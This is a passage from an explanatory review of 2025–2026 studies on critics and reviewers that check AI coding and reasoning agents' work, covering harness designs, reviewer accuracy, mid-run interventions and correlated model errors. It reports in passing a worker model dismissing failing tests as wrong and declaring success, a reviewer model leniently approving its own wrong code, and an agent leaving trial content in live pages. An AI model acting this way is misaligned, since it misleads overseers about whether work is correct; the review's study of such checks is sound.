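A critic might help in more runs than this share covers, because it may also catch a fault that began as a misread specification. But an extra check might not have rescued the runs in that group. In case studies, Cemri and colleagues changed the agents' role descriptions and the systems' architecture. They report a 15.6% improvement for ChatDev, a simulated software company that already had a quality-assurance phase, but they judged such fixes insufficient for reliable performance. The figure does not separate the effect of extra checking from that of the other changes. The systems also ran on GPT-4o and Claude 3, which are now several generations old.

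### Seventeen ways to check a coding agent

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested checking more directly in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*. They kept the workers and tasks fixed and changed only how the harness organised the checks. They compared 17 designs with a baseline harness that had none of them, using seven coding models and two sets of automatically graded tasks. Terminal-Bench contains command-line jobs, such as configuring a web server. SWE-bench Verified contains real bug reports from open-source projects, with tests that decide whether a fix works. The baseline solved 55.1% of the Terminal-Bench runs and 70.9% of the SWE-bench runs.

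For each of the four layers of designs, the table gives the range of average gains in percentage points and the cost as a multiple of the baseline.

| Layer | What the harness does | Terminal-Bench gain | SWE-bench gain | Cost (Terminal-Bench; SWE-bench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial instructions | Tells the worker at the start to run and test what it builds | +1.2 to +3.3 | −1.1 to +3.9 | 1.03–1.08; 0.93–0.94 |
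| Reminders | Repeats that advice after edits or every few turns | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.90–1.12; 0.85–0.89 |
| Completion gates | Makes the worker look again before it may finish | +0.7 to +6.0 | −0.5 to +6.2 | 1.60–1.76; 1.48–1.56 (designs that reject completion) |
| Independent review | Has a separate critic test the work and send back findings | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.13–1.25; 1.00–1.04 |

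The critic in every run was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Plus. It cost roughly a fifth as much per token as the most expensive workers, but more than the cheapest, DeepSeek V4-Flash. It started with a fresh context and received the task and the worker's changes. In two of the four review designs, it also received the worker's trajectory.

The critic's instructions set out three steps. It first lists the task's requirements and weights them by importance. It then tests each one by running the product in the worker's sandbox (an isolated copy of a computer) and working out the expected answer for itself. Finally, it gives a verdict, and it may approve only what one of its own tests has demonstrated. It may write temporary test files but may not alter the work. If it objects, the worker gets the findings, and the harness accepts the worker's next delivery without another review. On the ladder of authority,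 this critic can request one revision. It waits until the worker has finished, which avoids the risks of interrupting a task.

Review costs little because the critic is cheap to run and the worker resumes only if the critic objects. Whether it is worth the cost depends on how serious a failure would be.

### The missing test in regex-log

One of the run records in the paper shows step by step how a critic can help a model complete a task it would otherwise fail. The task, regex-log, is to write a regular expression (a text search pattern) that finds dates in log lines containing an IP address (a computer's numeric address). MiniMax-M2.5 wrote a pattern that worked only when the address came before the date, although the task did not require that order.

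In the run without a critic, the model tested its pattern repeatedly. When a test failed, it treated the test's expected result as wrong. It finished with 39 passes and no failures, but the grader rejected the pattern. The extra tests did not help because none of them checked the assumption about word order.

In a separate run with a critic, the same model made the same assumption and declared the task complete. The critic drew up eight requirements and tried the pattern on the line "logged 2024-05-20 from 192.168.1.1", but the pattern found nothing. The critic reported that seven requirements held and one failed because the date came before the IP address. The worker's first repair also failed, but it kept debugging until the pattern found the date, and this time the grader passed it.

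The critic needed no special knowledge for this. It read the same task description as the worker and thought of an example that the worker had not tried. Similarly, when Qwen3.7-Max translated a program from COBOL, an old business language, into Python, the critic tried an input that pushed an account balance below zero. The original program stored the number without a sign, but the new one wrote a minus sign, which made the record one character too long. The worker reproduced the fault and fixed it. A correct finding can also come too late. On another task, GLM-5.2's critic confirmed a real defect, but the run hit its 45-minute limit before the worker finished fixing it.

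### Would a second look by the worker do as well?

The completion gates test an alternative to a critic, making the worker check its own work again. Asking the worker to reread its changes gained less than a point on either Terminal-Bench or SWE-bench. Telling it to run what it had built raised the Terminal-Bench score by 2.6 to 4.5 points but changed the SWE-bench score by only −0.5 to 1.5 points.

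One design relies on a bluff. When a worker tries to finish, or once it has used 80% of its time, the harness tells it that an automated check has found the task incomplete and that it should keep working. Every worker gets this message, whether or not anything is wrong. The design gained 6.0 points on Terminal-Bench and 6.2 on SWE-bench, compared with 9.5 and 6.6 for the best review designs. After such a message, MiniMax-M2.5 found the word-order fault in regex-log by itself.

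The bluff is in effect a checker that flags everything. It helps on average, which suggests that these workers seldom ruin correct code when a checker wrongly rejects it, and that part of the critic's benefit comes from making the worker try again. Zhang and colleagues still recommend against self-checking at completion, mainly because the designs that reject every completion cost at least about 50% more than the baseline. A critic that approves correct work avoids most of that extra cost.

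Self-checking can also cause damage. When Kimi-K2.7-Code was asked to recheck a system that publishes web pages from stored code, it ran tests that wrote trial content into the live pages. It left the content there and failed the task. The critic works in the same sandbox and could in principle make the same mistake, so its instructions restrict it to temporary files.

### More rounds and more critics

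The researchers also varied the number of reviews on Terminal-Bench, using the design with the smallest average gain on that benchmark. That design's baseline was 56.8%, slightly higher than the others.

| Review | Accuracy | Total cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| One critic, one round | 62.7% | $0.47 |
| One critic, up to two rounds | 65.6% | $0.61 |
| One critic, up to four rounds | 66.1% | $0.77 |
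| Two critics, one round | 64.4% | $0.60 |
| Four critics, one round | 65.8% | $0.62 |

The first round of review added 5.9 points, the second 2.9, and the third and fourth together 0.5. Four critics reviewing the same delivery did almost as well as four rounds. They cost 19% less because the worker received all their findings at once and revised only once. Critics that share a model also share its regular blind spots, so one would expect later reviews to add less.

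The averages also hide movement in both directions. A second round lifted Qwen3.7-Max from 59.5% to 70.2% and lowered Kimi-K2.7-Code from 60.7% to 58.3%.

### How far can the gains be trusted?

Review did not help every model on SWE-bench. DeepSeek V4-Flash lost 3.4 points under one review design and 2.3 under another, and GLM-5.2 lost 3.4 under one, while Kimi-K2.7-Code gained between 13.8 and 20.7. Without Kimi, the average gains of the four review designs fall to between 1.9 and 4.8 points, compared with 6.7 for the bluff, which forces a retry. On this benchmark, a critic's advantage over a forced retry is therefore its lower cost, plus higher accuracy for Kimi alone.

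Results on Terminal-Bench were more even. Only one of the 28 combinations of model and review design lost accuracy, by 1.2 points, or about one run.

A third set of tasks, VisualBench, has the same weakness as SWE-bench. It consists of 18 jobs, such as building a playable game or an interactive chart. Human raters compared pairs of results without knowing which had been reviewed. On average, reviewed work won more comparisons than it lost, by 13.2 to 23.8 percentage points. But Qwen3.8-Max had margins of 71 to 92 points, and without it the average margins fall to between about 4 and 13.

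The study used only 31 of Terminal-Bench's 89 coding tasks and about 30 from SWE-bench Verified. Each model ran each task three times per design, so the result of a single run changes a model's accuracy by more than one percentage point. If the runs were independent, chance would typically shift one model's gain by about 7 points and the seven-model average by nearly 3. Most of the average gains from review are larger than this variation would likely produce, but the differences among the four review designs are not, and most single-model results are weak evidence on their own.

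The choice of tasks may also inflate the gains. Zhang and colleagues picked tasks of varying difficulty, using baseline results to make sure that some had room for improvement. A full benchmark with more tasks that every model solves, or that none can, would probably show smaller changes. If the runs used for selection also served as the baseline, some of the apparent improvement would come from failures that a second run would have avoided anyway. All 17 designs beat the baseline on Terminal-Bench on average, as would happen if the baseline results were slightly low by chance. Comparisons between designs do not have this problem.

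SWE-bench Verified has known faults too. OpenAI, which published this version of the benchmark in 2024, said in February 2026 that the benchmark no longer measures frontier coding ability. According to The Decoder, OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that models had seen some of the problems in training. The reviewed and unreviewed runs faced the same tests, so these faults mostly make the comparison less precise. But they also limit how much a critic can help by checking the worker's code against the bug report, since the tests may require something the report never mentioned.

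### Reviewers that barely beat a coin flip

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) studied what happens when a coding agent works for a long time without being checked. They built 280 chains of 20 requests from the histories of 140 Python projects. The agent receives each request in a fresh conversation and works on the code left by the previous request. Hidden tests grade every step, but the agent never sees the results. Ten models completed between 66% and 84% of the individual requests, but on average they finished only 51% of the chains with everything working.

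The obvious remedy is a second agent that reviews each change, so the researchers tested the same ten models as reviewers. They collected 109 wrong implementations by each model and paired each with a correct implementation of the same request by the same model. Every reviewer judged all 2,180 items without being told which model had written them. Reviewers could write and run tests, within a limit of 60 model calls and 45 minutes of running time per item.

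On average, the reviewers were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Seven were lenient, accepting 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations and rejecting at most 8% of the correct ones. The three GPT models were strict, rejecting 42% to 58% of the correct ones. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, but it accepted 92% of the correct code and 77% of the wrong code, so it was only about 1.2 times as likely to accept correct code as wrong code. For GPT-6 Astra, that ratio was about 1.03, so its approval was almost no evidence that the code was correct.

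The GPT models were strict reviewers, but less so of their own work. Each accepted 68% to 82% of its own wrong implementations, compared with 37% to 52% of those by other models.

### Running checks, or only reading?

These reviewers nearly always ran the code, as the critic in the 17-design comparison had to. According to the records, the reviewer's own tests ran and exercised the code in 94% to 98% of reviews, and counting only those reviews changes no rate by more than two points.

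The reviewers' tests ran, but they failed the wrong version and passed the correct one in only 2% to 13% of the pairs. In a related trial, four models wrote tests from the specification alone, and only 30% to 56% of those test suites passed the correct code written by the project's human developers. The models had evidently tested for things that the specification did not require.

The workers had the same problem. They ran tests before 97% of submissions, but submissions that followed a passing run still failed the hidden tests 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for all submissions. A model that has misunderstood a request will write tests that repeat the misunderstanding, as MiniMax-M2.5 did with its 39 passes. Running code is useful when the test introduces something new, such as a line that starts with the date.

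### Harder tasks, or less to go on?

The errors in the chains were probably harder to see than those in regex-log. In 44% of cases, a chain first went wrong because the agent broke something that already worked, usually a feature it had added for an earlier request. A reviewer that judges the code against the current request may have no reason to test that feature. Reviewers also could not fairly be expected to catch some errors. A second model re-ran disputed cases and confirmed that in 795 of 4,787 failures (17%), the hidden test was stricter than the specification or contradicted it. Models assigned these labels and no person checked them, so both percentages are rough. The lenient reviewers rejected at most 23% of the wrong code, so even if 17% of the errors in the review sample were impossible to catch, they missed most of the rest.

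What the critic is allowed to see seems to matter less. In both studies, the critic had the task, the code and a place to run the code. Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a critic does better with the worker's full trajectory. On Terminal-Bench, the trajectory raised the gain by about 2.5 points. On SWE-bench, it raised the gain by one point under one review strategy and lowered it by 2.7 points under the other. On VisualBench, it made the results worse. It also made the critic 29% to 43% more expensive on the coding tasks. Zhang and colleagues recommend giving the critic only the task and the changes.

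### A poor judge can still be a useful critic

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies measured different things. Cuadron and Gupta measured verdicts, while the 17-design comparison measured how often the work was correct after the worker had responded to them. As in the model of a single step, the correctness of the final work also depends on how often the worker fixes real errors and how often it spoils correct work.

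The chain experiments measured both rates. When the researchers correctly told GPT-6 Astra that verification had failed, the model repaired 45% of its failed requests in one round. When they randomly rejected correct submissions by GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6, about 98% still passed after the needless repair. False alarms therefore led to damage about 2% of the time, far below the 30% assumed in the earlier example of a ten-step chain.

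Suppose such a worker delivers 1,000 pieces of work, 750 of them correct, and a reviewer with GPT-6 Astra's error rates checks them. The reviewer would accept 40% of the wrong ones and reject 58% of the correct ones.

| Use of the reviewer | Calculation | Share of work that is right |
|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 750 of 1,000 | 75% |
| Gate that releases only accepted work | 315 right and 100 wrong released | 76% of what it releases |
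| One request for revision | 150 wrong ones sent back, 68 repaired; 435 right ones sent back, 9 spoiled | 81% |
| Every piece sent back, with no review | 250 wrong ones sent back, 113 repaired; 750 right ones sent back, 15 spoiled | 85% |

This reviewer is nearly worthless as a gate, and it withholds more than half of the good work. As a critic that can ask for one revision, it adds about six points, similar to the gains in the 17-design comparison. Sending everything back adds even more, which is also why the bluff worked, but it means reopening all 1,000 pieces instead of 585.

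This calculation combines rates from separate trials, so it is only illustrative. The workers in the false-alarm trial were told only that verification had failed, and a critic that invents a specific fault might mislead a worker more. False alarms also do more harm as they become more frequent. In the chains, wrongly rejecting one in ten correct submissions lowered completion by at most 2 points, but wrongly rejecting half of them erased most of the gain from true alarms.

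The critic in the 17-design comparison seems to have done better than this near-random reviewer. On Terminal-Bench, it beat the bluff by 3.5 points at a lower cost, which is hard to explain unless its findings contained real information, as they plainly did in regex-log. On SWE-bench, it was only 0.4 points more accurate, so those results provide little evidence of how well it could judge the code. They are good evidence for letting a critic ask for a revision, but not for letting it decide alone what to release.

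### What an outside verdict is worth

Cuadron and Gupta also measured what a checker could achieve if it never made a mistake. After each request that failed the hidden tests, they told the agent only that verification had failed and allowed it one repair. Average chain completion rose from 51% to 59%. Individual models gained between 1 and 22 points, but the repairs broke existing features in an additional 3% to 9% of chains.

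Part of the benefit came on later requests in the chain. In a version of the experiment with five models, the next request failed 3% to 12% of the time when the agent had repaired its mistake, and 23% to 31% when it had not. Easier mistakes are more likely to get repaired, and easier requests may follow them, so the repair does not explain the whole difference. But when three of the models attempted the same later requests on the developers' own correct code, they failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often than on code with an undetected mistake. Tests on single tasks, such as the 17-design comparison, do not measure whether a critic prevents these later failures.

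Adding detail to a rejection helped more than repeating it. For GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3, repeating the bare rejection up to eight times raised the share of mistakes repaired from 30% to between 54% and 59%, with little improvement after the fourth round. A single rejection that named the failing tests helped as much as about three bare ones. The critic in regex-log gave its worker the same kind of detail by sending back the exact line on which the pattern had failed.

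## Why can an accurate critic fail to help, or do harm?

GPT-6 Astra was little better than chance at judging finished code, but it might still help as a critic because coding agents rarely spoil good work after a false alarm. By contrast, Vasudev and colleagues trained a critic that predicted agents' failures very well, but when it intervened while the agents worked, one agent's success rate fell by more than 25 percentage points.

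### A good predictor of failure

The critic was Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model that the researchers trained on 7,636 steps from agents' runs. It reads a run in progress and estimates the probability that the run will fail. On tasks it had not seen in training, its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) was 0.94. This means that if one step is picked at random from a failed run and another from a successful run, there is a 94% chance that the critic gives the step from the failed run the higher score. Guessing would give 50%.

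AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not measure how often a critic will raise false alarms. This critic raised an alarm whenever the predicted probability of failure exceeded 0.6. Suppose another critic with the same threshold gave every step of a successful run 0.7 and every step of a failed run 0.9. Its AUROC would be 1, but it would interrupt every run. The first critic's training labels also came from the outcome of the whole run, so a high score means that the run resembles runs that failed, and the step that triggers the alarm may be sound.

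When the score passed 0.6, the software either undid the agent's latest step and let it try again, or kept the step and added a message asking the agent to reconsider. An agent had 15 steps per task, and the critic could intervene up to three times. The researchers tried both methods with the critic's raw scores and with scores adjusted for overconfidence, for a total of four variants. They used 30 GAIA tasks, 202 simulated household tasks from ALFWorld, and 100 questions from HotPotQA, which require combining several facts.

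| Tasks | Worker | Success alone | Success with the critic, worst to best variant | Best change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 49.7–54.7% | −2.3 |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7–70.3% | 0.0 |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7–38.5% | −25.5 |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 8.9–14.5% | −4.4 |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3–31.1% | −3.3 |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 12.2–16.7% | −30.0 |
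| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 6.9–8.6% | +2.8 |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 13.4–15.8% | +1.1 |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 15.3–16.6% | +0.5 |

MiniMax's losses on HotPotQA and GAIA are far too large to be due to chance. The GAIA losses for the other two models are less certain, because with 30 tasks the experiment could reliably detect only changes of about 12 points or more.

The ALFWorld gain is weak evidence that the critic helped. If the critic made no difference, a gain of 2.8 points would occur by chance about 1.4% of the time, but this was the best of four variants, which raises that probability to as much as 6%. An agent that succeeds on 6% of tasks also cannot lose more than 6 points, so a collapse like MiniMax's could hardly have occurred on ALFWorld.

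### How a warning ruins a correct answer

One HotPotQA question asks which star of the sitcom "Roseanne" appears in the film *Scream 2*. Qwen-3-8B had the correct answer, Laurie Metcalf, at its first step. The critic intervened, and the agent began to search instead. The search triggered another intervention, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. MiniMax often did the same, and the share of its HotPotQA runs that ended without an answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

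Vasudev and colleagues trace every disrupted run on HotPotQA and GAIA to an intervention in the first two steps, in cases where the agent would have succeeded at once on its own. False alarms were common. In one pass through 100 HotPotQA questions, Qwen solved 58 by itself, but the critic intervened at least three times on 78. Qwen failed only 42 questions alone, so at least 36 of those 78 were ones it could solve without help. Earlier alarms probably provoked some of the steps that triggered later ones.

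The researchers also tested interventions at random moments, at the same average rate as the critic's. Qwen's success rate was 57% without interventions, 51% with the critic, and 49% with random interventions. The researchers conclude that most of the harm comes from intervening at all. The result also suggests that, at this threshold, the critic's timing was hardly better than chance, despite its AUROC. Raising the threshold to 0.7 increased the success rate to 54%, still below that of the unaided agent.

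A fuller warning had mixed effects. When the agent's own model wrote an explanation to replace the standard message, Qwen's success rate rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, while MiniMax's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%. It is unclear why MiniMax is so sensitive. The paper attributes the drop to 7.3 disruptions for every recovery, but the published counts are 62 disruptions and 61 recoveries, which could not produce a drop that large.

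### What could perfect prediction achieve?

To separate the critic's accuracy from the effect of intervening, the researchers calculated what would happen if the critic predicted failure perfectly and undid steps only in runs that would otherwise fail. HotPotQA success would rise by only 7.7 points for Qwen, 4.7 for GLM and 4.0 for MiniMax. This critic would never disrupt a run that was going to succeed. The gains are small because undoing a step rescues only 11% to 18% of failing runs.

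Running the agent twice and always keeping the better result would add 11.0, 6.7 and 11.0 points. This implies that a second attempt succeeds in 23% to 31% of the cases where the first fails, a higher rate than the intervention achieves. But choosing between finished runs can be hard. In a small trial where only one of the two runs had succeeded, selecting by the critic's scores gave the successful run in 7 of 11 cases for GLM and 2 of 8 for Qwen.

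The same figures show how much of the disruption could be chance. If a second unaided run rescues 11 of Qwen's 100 questions, it should also fail about 11 that the first run solved. In the pass described above, the critic's run failed 11 questions that the unaided run had solved and rescued only 7. Qwen's small loss therefore does not show that the critic disrupted more answers than a repeat run would have. MiniMax's net loss of about 26 questions in 100 is large enough to show that the critic did so there.

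These ceilings apply to undoing a step and trying again. They do not limit a critic that gives the worker information it lacks.

### A larger critic and a 50-task pilot

A critic with 14 billion parameters, 23 times as many as the small one, predicted failure no better. Trained with the same settings, it had an AUROC of 0.905, compared with 0.936 for the small critic. The best of four configurations of the larger critic reached 0.927, and one fell to 0.752. Vasudev and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety in the training data. They never let a larger critic intervene, so the experiment does not show whether one would disrupt agents less.

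Because critics' accuracy did not predict their effect, the researchers recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks before deployment. They would use the critic only if the agent's failure rate is well above the break-even threshold. They also advise against intervening in the first two steps. If disruptions are more likely than recoveries, they prefer running the agent several times and choosing among the results.

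Such a pilot is much better for detecting serious harm than for confirming a small benefit. On 50 HotPotQA questions, MiniMax should solve about 32 alone and 19 with the critic, a gap large enough to detect easily. The ALFWorld pilot seems to have included only 16 successes without the critic, too few to reliably predict a gain of a few points.

The advice about early steps may not apply to every task either. When the researchers allowed interventions only late in the run on ALFWorld, Qwen's gain over its unaided success rate of 5.8% disappeared. It succeeded 5.8% of the time with warnings and 4.3% with undone steps.

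### Correct criticism that the worker ignores

A critic can also be right without changing the outcome. In *Precise but Uncoupled*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of organising criticism on 4,181 competition mathematics problems. All the agents ran on gpt-oss-120b. In a pipeline, a planner outlined a solution, an executor produced an answer, and a reviewer approved it or sent back a diagnosis. In a discussion group, three agents worked on a shared answer, and all had to approve it before submission.

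The researchers measured uptake, which is how often a correct warning led to a different answer. For each case in which a reviewer objected to a wrong answer, they compared the final answer before the objection with the one immediately after it. Any change counted as uptake, even if the new answer was also wrong.

| Measure | Pipeline | Discussion group |
|---|---|---|
| Share of warnings that were right (precision) | 86.1% | 64.4% |
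| Share of wrong answers that drew a warning (catch rate) | 75.4% | 87.2% |
| Uptake after a correct warning | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Share of those changed answers that were right | 15.1% | 30.6% |
| Repairs per correct warning | 5.1% | 28.6% |
| Correct answers that survived a false alarm | 92.1% | 70.8% |
| Final accuracy | 85.2% | 89.2% |

The pipeline's reviewer was more precise, but the executor usually kept its answer. That explains only part of the difference in repairs. If the executor had changed its answer as often as the group did, and the share of its changes that were right had stayed at 15.1%, repairs would have risen from 5% to about 14% of correct warnings, which is half the group's rate.

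An example from the paper shows how an answer can change without becoming correct. The problem asks for the largest starting value that keeps a sequence of numbers bounded. The executor answered 1, and the reviewer correctly objected that slightly larger values also work. The reviewer proposed √(1 + 2⁻²⁰¹⁹), but the pipeline submitted 1 anyway. The correct value is 1 + 2⁻²⁰²⁰, very slightly larger than the reviewer's, so accepting the correction would still have produced a wrong answer.

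Because the executor is separate from the critic, it can ignore bad advice as well as good. False alarms led to wrong answers about 8% of the time in the pipeline and 29% in the group. On net, review raised the share of correct answers by 5.8 points in the pipeline and 6.7 in the group. Since these gains are similar, most of the group's lead in final accuracy probably came from something other than review, such as better first drafts. The group also generated about 50% more text per problem.

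To increase uptake in the pipeline, the researchers required the executor to begin by acknowledging the reviewer's point. Uptake instead fell to 17.5% or 20% (the paper gives both figures), and final accuracy fell from 85.2% to 82.5%. The executor could follow the instruction without changing its answer. Another attempt, which placed the criticism directly beside the executor's current work, raised accuracy to 86.3%, although uptake was still only about a quarter.

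A smaller trial with another model, Gemma 3, is further reason not to treat uptake as a goal in itself. Uptake was 9% in the pipeline and 74% in the group, but the pipeline solved more of the 835 problems (65.6%, compared with 58.7% for the group).

### A critic with the last word

Other agents cannot ignore a critic's correction if the critic gives the final answer. Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, studied this arrangement with multiple-choice questions. A planner proposes an answer, an executor sees it and answers again, and a critic sees both and gives the final answer. Barrak tested eight combinations of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, counting a repair when a role changed the previous role's wrong answer to a correct one, and harm when a role changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

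| Model | Repairs as executor | Harm as executor | Repairs as critic | Harm as critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.27% | 0.25% | 2.66% | 0.25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.01% | 0.25% | 3.04% | 1.90% |
| GPT-4o | 2.28% | 1.33% | 5.20% | 0.89% |

Barrak describes these rates as totals for all experiments, but they appear to come only from AGIEval, a set of 263 exam questions, because they exactly match the other results published for that set. They are also shares of all questions, including those the critic received with correct answers, so they understate how often a critic fixed a wrong answer.

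Converted from percentages back into counts, the planners' wrong answers across the eight combinations came to 377 out of 2,104. The executors reduced this to 287, and the critics reduced it further to 228. The critics corrected 78 of the 287 wrong answers (27%) and made 19 of the 1,817 correct ones wrong (1%). At those rates, a critic corrects more answers than it spoils whenever more than about 4% of the answers it receives are wrong, and here nearly 14% were.

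Many of the repairs corrected mistakes by weak planners. GPT-4o's plans contained a wrong answer on 40% of the AGIEval questions, compared with 7% for Gemini's. Gemini alone scored 92.4%, and a chain of three Gemini copies scored 93.5%. These models are now well behind the frontier, and a critic that re-answers a multiple-choice question is much like another worker. The study still shows that the last agent in a chain can overrule the others without doing much damage.

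### Why does review of finished work help more?

The mid-run critic harmed agents or barely helped them, while a separate critic that reviewed finished code raised success by several points. The two experiments differed in several ways at once.

| Setting | When the critic acts | What the worker receives | Worker right without it | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | During the run | A reversed step or a general warning | 57–70% | −29 to 0 |
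| ALFWorld | During the run | A reversed step or a general warning | 6–16% | −1 to +3 |
| Terminal-Bench | After delivery | Findings from the critic's own tests | 55% | +6 to +10 |
| SWE-bench Verified | After delivery | Findings from the critic's own tests | 71% | +4 to +7 |
| AGIEval | After the executor's answer | Nothing, since the critic's answer is final | 86% | +3 |

Agents succeeded about as often on HotPotQA as on the two coding benchmarks, but the critic's effect was negative or zero on HotPotQA and positive on the coding benchmarks. The agents' success rate without a critic therefore doesn't explain the difference. The critics must have differed in how often they rescued or disrupted a run.

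Timing is a plausible reason, and part of the mechanism is well documented. An agent interrupted by the critic can run out of steps and deliver nothing, as MiniMax often did, whereas a worker under final review has already produced something. But timing cannot fully explain the problem. In Zhang and colleagues' coding experiments, reminders during the run helped more on Terminal-Bench than asking the worker to reread its finished changes. Those reminders asked for tests and did not reverse any work or predict failure.

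Development trials for *Vestrum* (2026), a method that learns how to design a harness from a few long runs, are consistent with this. Adding a check when a coding agent tried to stop made no difference, while the final design kept a check before each edit. The researchers adopted the pre-edit check together with three other changes, so its separate effect is unknown.

The quality of the evidence may matter more than the timing, though this is an inference. A critic that returns a failing input gives a coding agent something it can run, while the HotPotQA agents learned only that they might be wrong. A bare claim of failure can still help a coding agent, as the bluff in Zhang and colleagues' experiment did. This may be because the agent can check the claim by testing its program, whereas an agent with no such test can only reconsider its answer.

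Rates of damage fit this explanation. After a needless rejection, Cuadron and Gupta's coding agents spoiled about 2% of correct work. In the mathematics pipeline the figure was 8%, and on HotPotQA MiniMax with the critic failed at least 40% of the questions it could solve alone. But these studies used different models, tasks and numbers of alarms. How a system handles criticism evidently matters too, since the mathematics group spoiled 29% of correct answers with the same model and problems as the pipeline.

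None of these experiments varied only the evidence given with the critic's objection. A direct test would give the same worker the same correct objection at the same moment, but include a reproducible failure in only half the runs. It would also need mistaken objections, since a convincing one might do more damage than a vague one.

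## Does the checker need to be independent of the worker?

A checker adds little if it misses the worker's errors. It can catch a large share of the errors in a general test set but a small share of a particular worker's errors, because the checker and the worker may share a misunderstanding. A designer can make a checker more independent of the worker in four ways.

| Kind of independence | What the designer changes | How it could help | What can still go wrong |
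|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | The checker starts a new session without the worker's conversation | It never reads the reasoning behind the error | It has the same gaps in its knowledge |
| Different model | The checker runs on another model | It may know what the worker's model does not | Both models may have learned the same mistake |
| Different evidence | The checker compares the work with an oracle outside both models, such as a payment record | The oracle stays the same whatever either model concludes | Both may misread what the user wanted |
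| Separate enforcement | Software outside the worker's control acts on the verdict | The worker cannot ignore a correct warning | The checker may never give the warning |

Most experiments change several of these factors at once, or too few of them. Zhang and colleagues' coding experiments used the same critic throughout, running on a Qwen model. It helped Qwen workers more than other workers on Terminal-Bench but less on SWE-bench.

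### A fresh context

A worker's conversation contains the assumptions that led to its mistakes, so a checker that reads it may accept them. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested whether withholding the conversation from the checker helps. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 items, including code, tutorials and presentation scripts in Korean, each with five planted errors. The same model then reviewed them, either in the session that had produced them or in a new one. Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of planted errors found with the share of findings that matched a planted error.

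Reviews in a new session that contained only the finished work scored 28.6%. A single review in the original session scored 27.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A second review in the original session, with the first still visible, scored 21.7%, significantly worse than the new session. A new session that also included the original request scored 23.8%. These results are better evidence against repeating a review in the same session than for using a new session in general.

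Song's first version claimed a clear advantage over the single self-review. Song later excluded one self-review run because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. The advantage is statistically significant only if that run is included.

Song also cites a study by Tsui (2026) of 14 open models without reasoning training. These models often failed to correct an error in their own output but corrected the identical error when it appeared to come from outside. This "blind spot" averaged 64.5%. This is much stronger evidence that context matters, though current agents mostly run on reasoning models.

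### Do different models make different mistakes?

A fresh session doesn't give a model knowledge that it lacks. Another model might have that knowledge, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that models often make the same mistakes. The study compared 71 models on about 14,000 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they picked among the wrong options at random. Some overlap is unsurprising, because some wrong options are more tempting than others.

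Coming from the same company raised this agreement by only about 2 percentage points, while a model one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed with others about 5 points more often. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, mistakes they shared with the grader counted as correct. This inflated the scores of models weaker than the grader, especially those from the same company.

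*Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports the same problem among recent models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 picked the better of two responses 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Suppose a worker and a checker are each wrong on 8% of such items. If their errors were independent, the checker would also be wrong on 8% of the items the worker got wrong. With a correlation of 0.56, it would be wrong on about 60% of them.

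The six frontier models' errors were about as correlated between companies (0.42) as among three of Google's Gemini models (0.40). Frontier models and small open models had nearly unrelated errors (0.07), so a weaker checker would be more independent, but it would also be wrong more often. On one dataset, a majority vote of six frontier and five open models was right 91.5% of the time, while a vote of just GPT, Claude and Grok was right 93.3% of the time. On a second dataset, where the frontier models were much less accurate, the vote of all eleven models did best.

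Even a different type of judge may not help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with specialised decision models and finds that the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors.

### When a second model helps

A checker can still help when it shares only some of the worker's errors. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 open models as both solvers and checkers on nine sets of questions. It measured a checker's value as the accuracy of the answers the checker accepted minus the accuracy of all the answers. This gain was smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when they checked those of another model family. The more a checker's own solutions resembled the solver's, the more wrong answers it accepted.

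Part of the advantage of checking other model families may arise because a strong model is then often checking weaker ones, which leave more errors to remove. Lu and colleagues also suggest that some models gain little from a separate self-check because they already check themselves while solving the problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the answers from Qwen3 models.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, reused the 30 pieces of work and had models from other companies review them. GPT-5.4 scored 32.3%, not significantly above the 28.6% for Claude in a fresh session. Google's lightweight Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 24.0%. Combining different models gave the clearest gain. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 planted errors, compared with 64 for two reviews by Claude.

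But two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of the 145 errors, nearly as many as the mixed pair's 82. GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. The scoring program may also have undercounted Claude's findings, because it matched them against Korean descriptions of the errors and 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the first run were in English.

### Do judges favour their own work?

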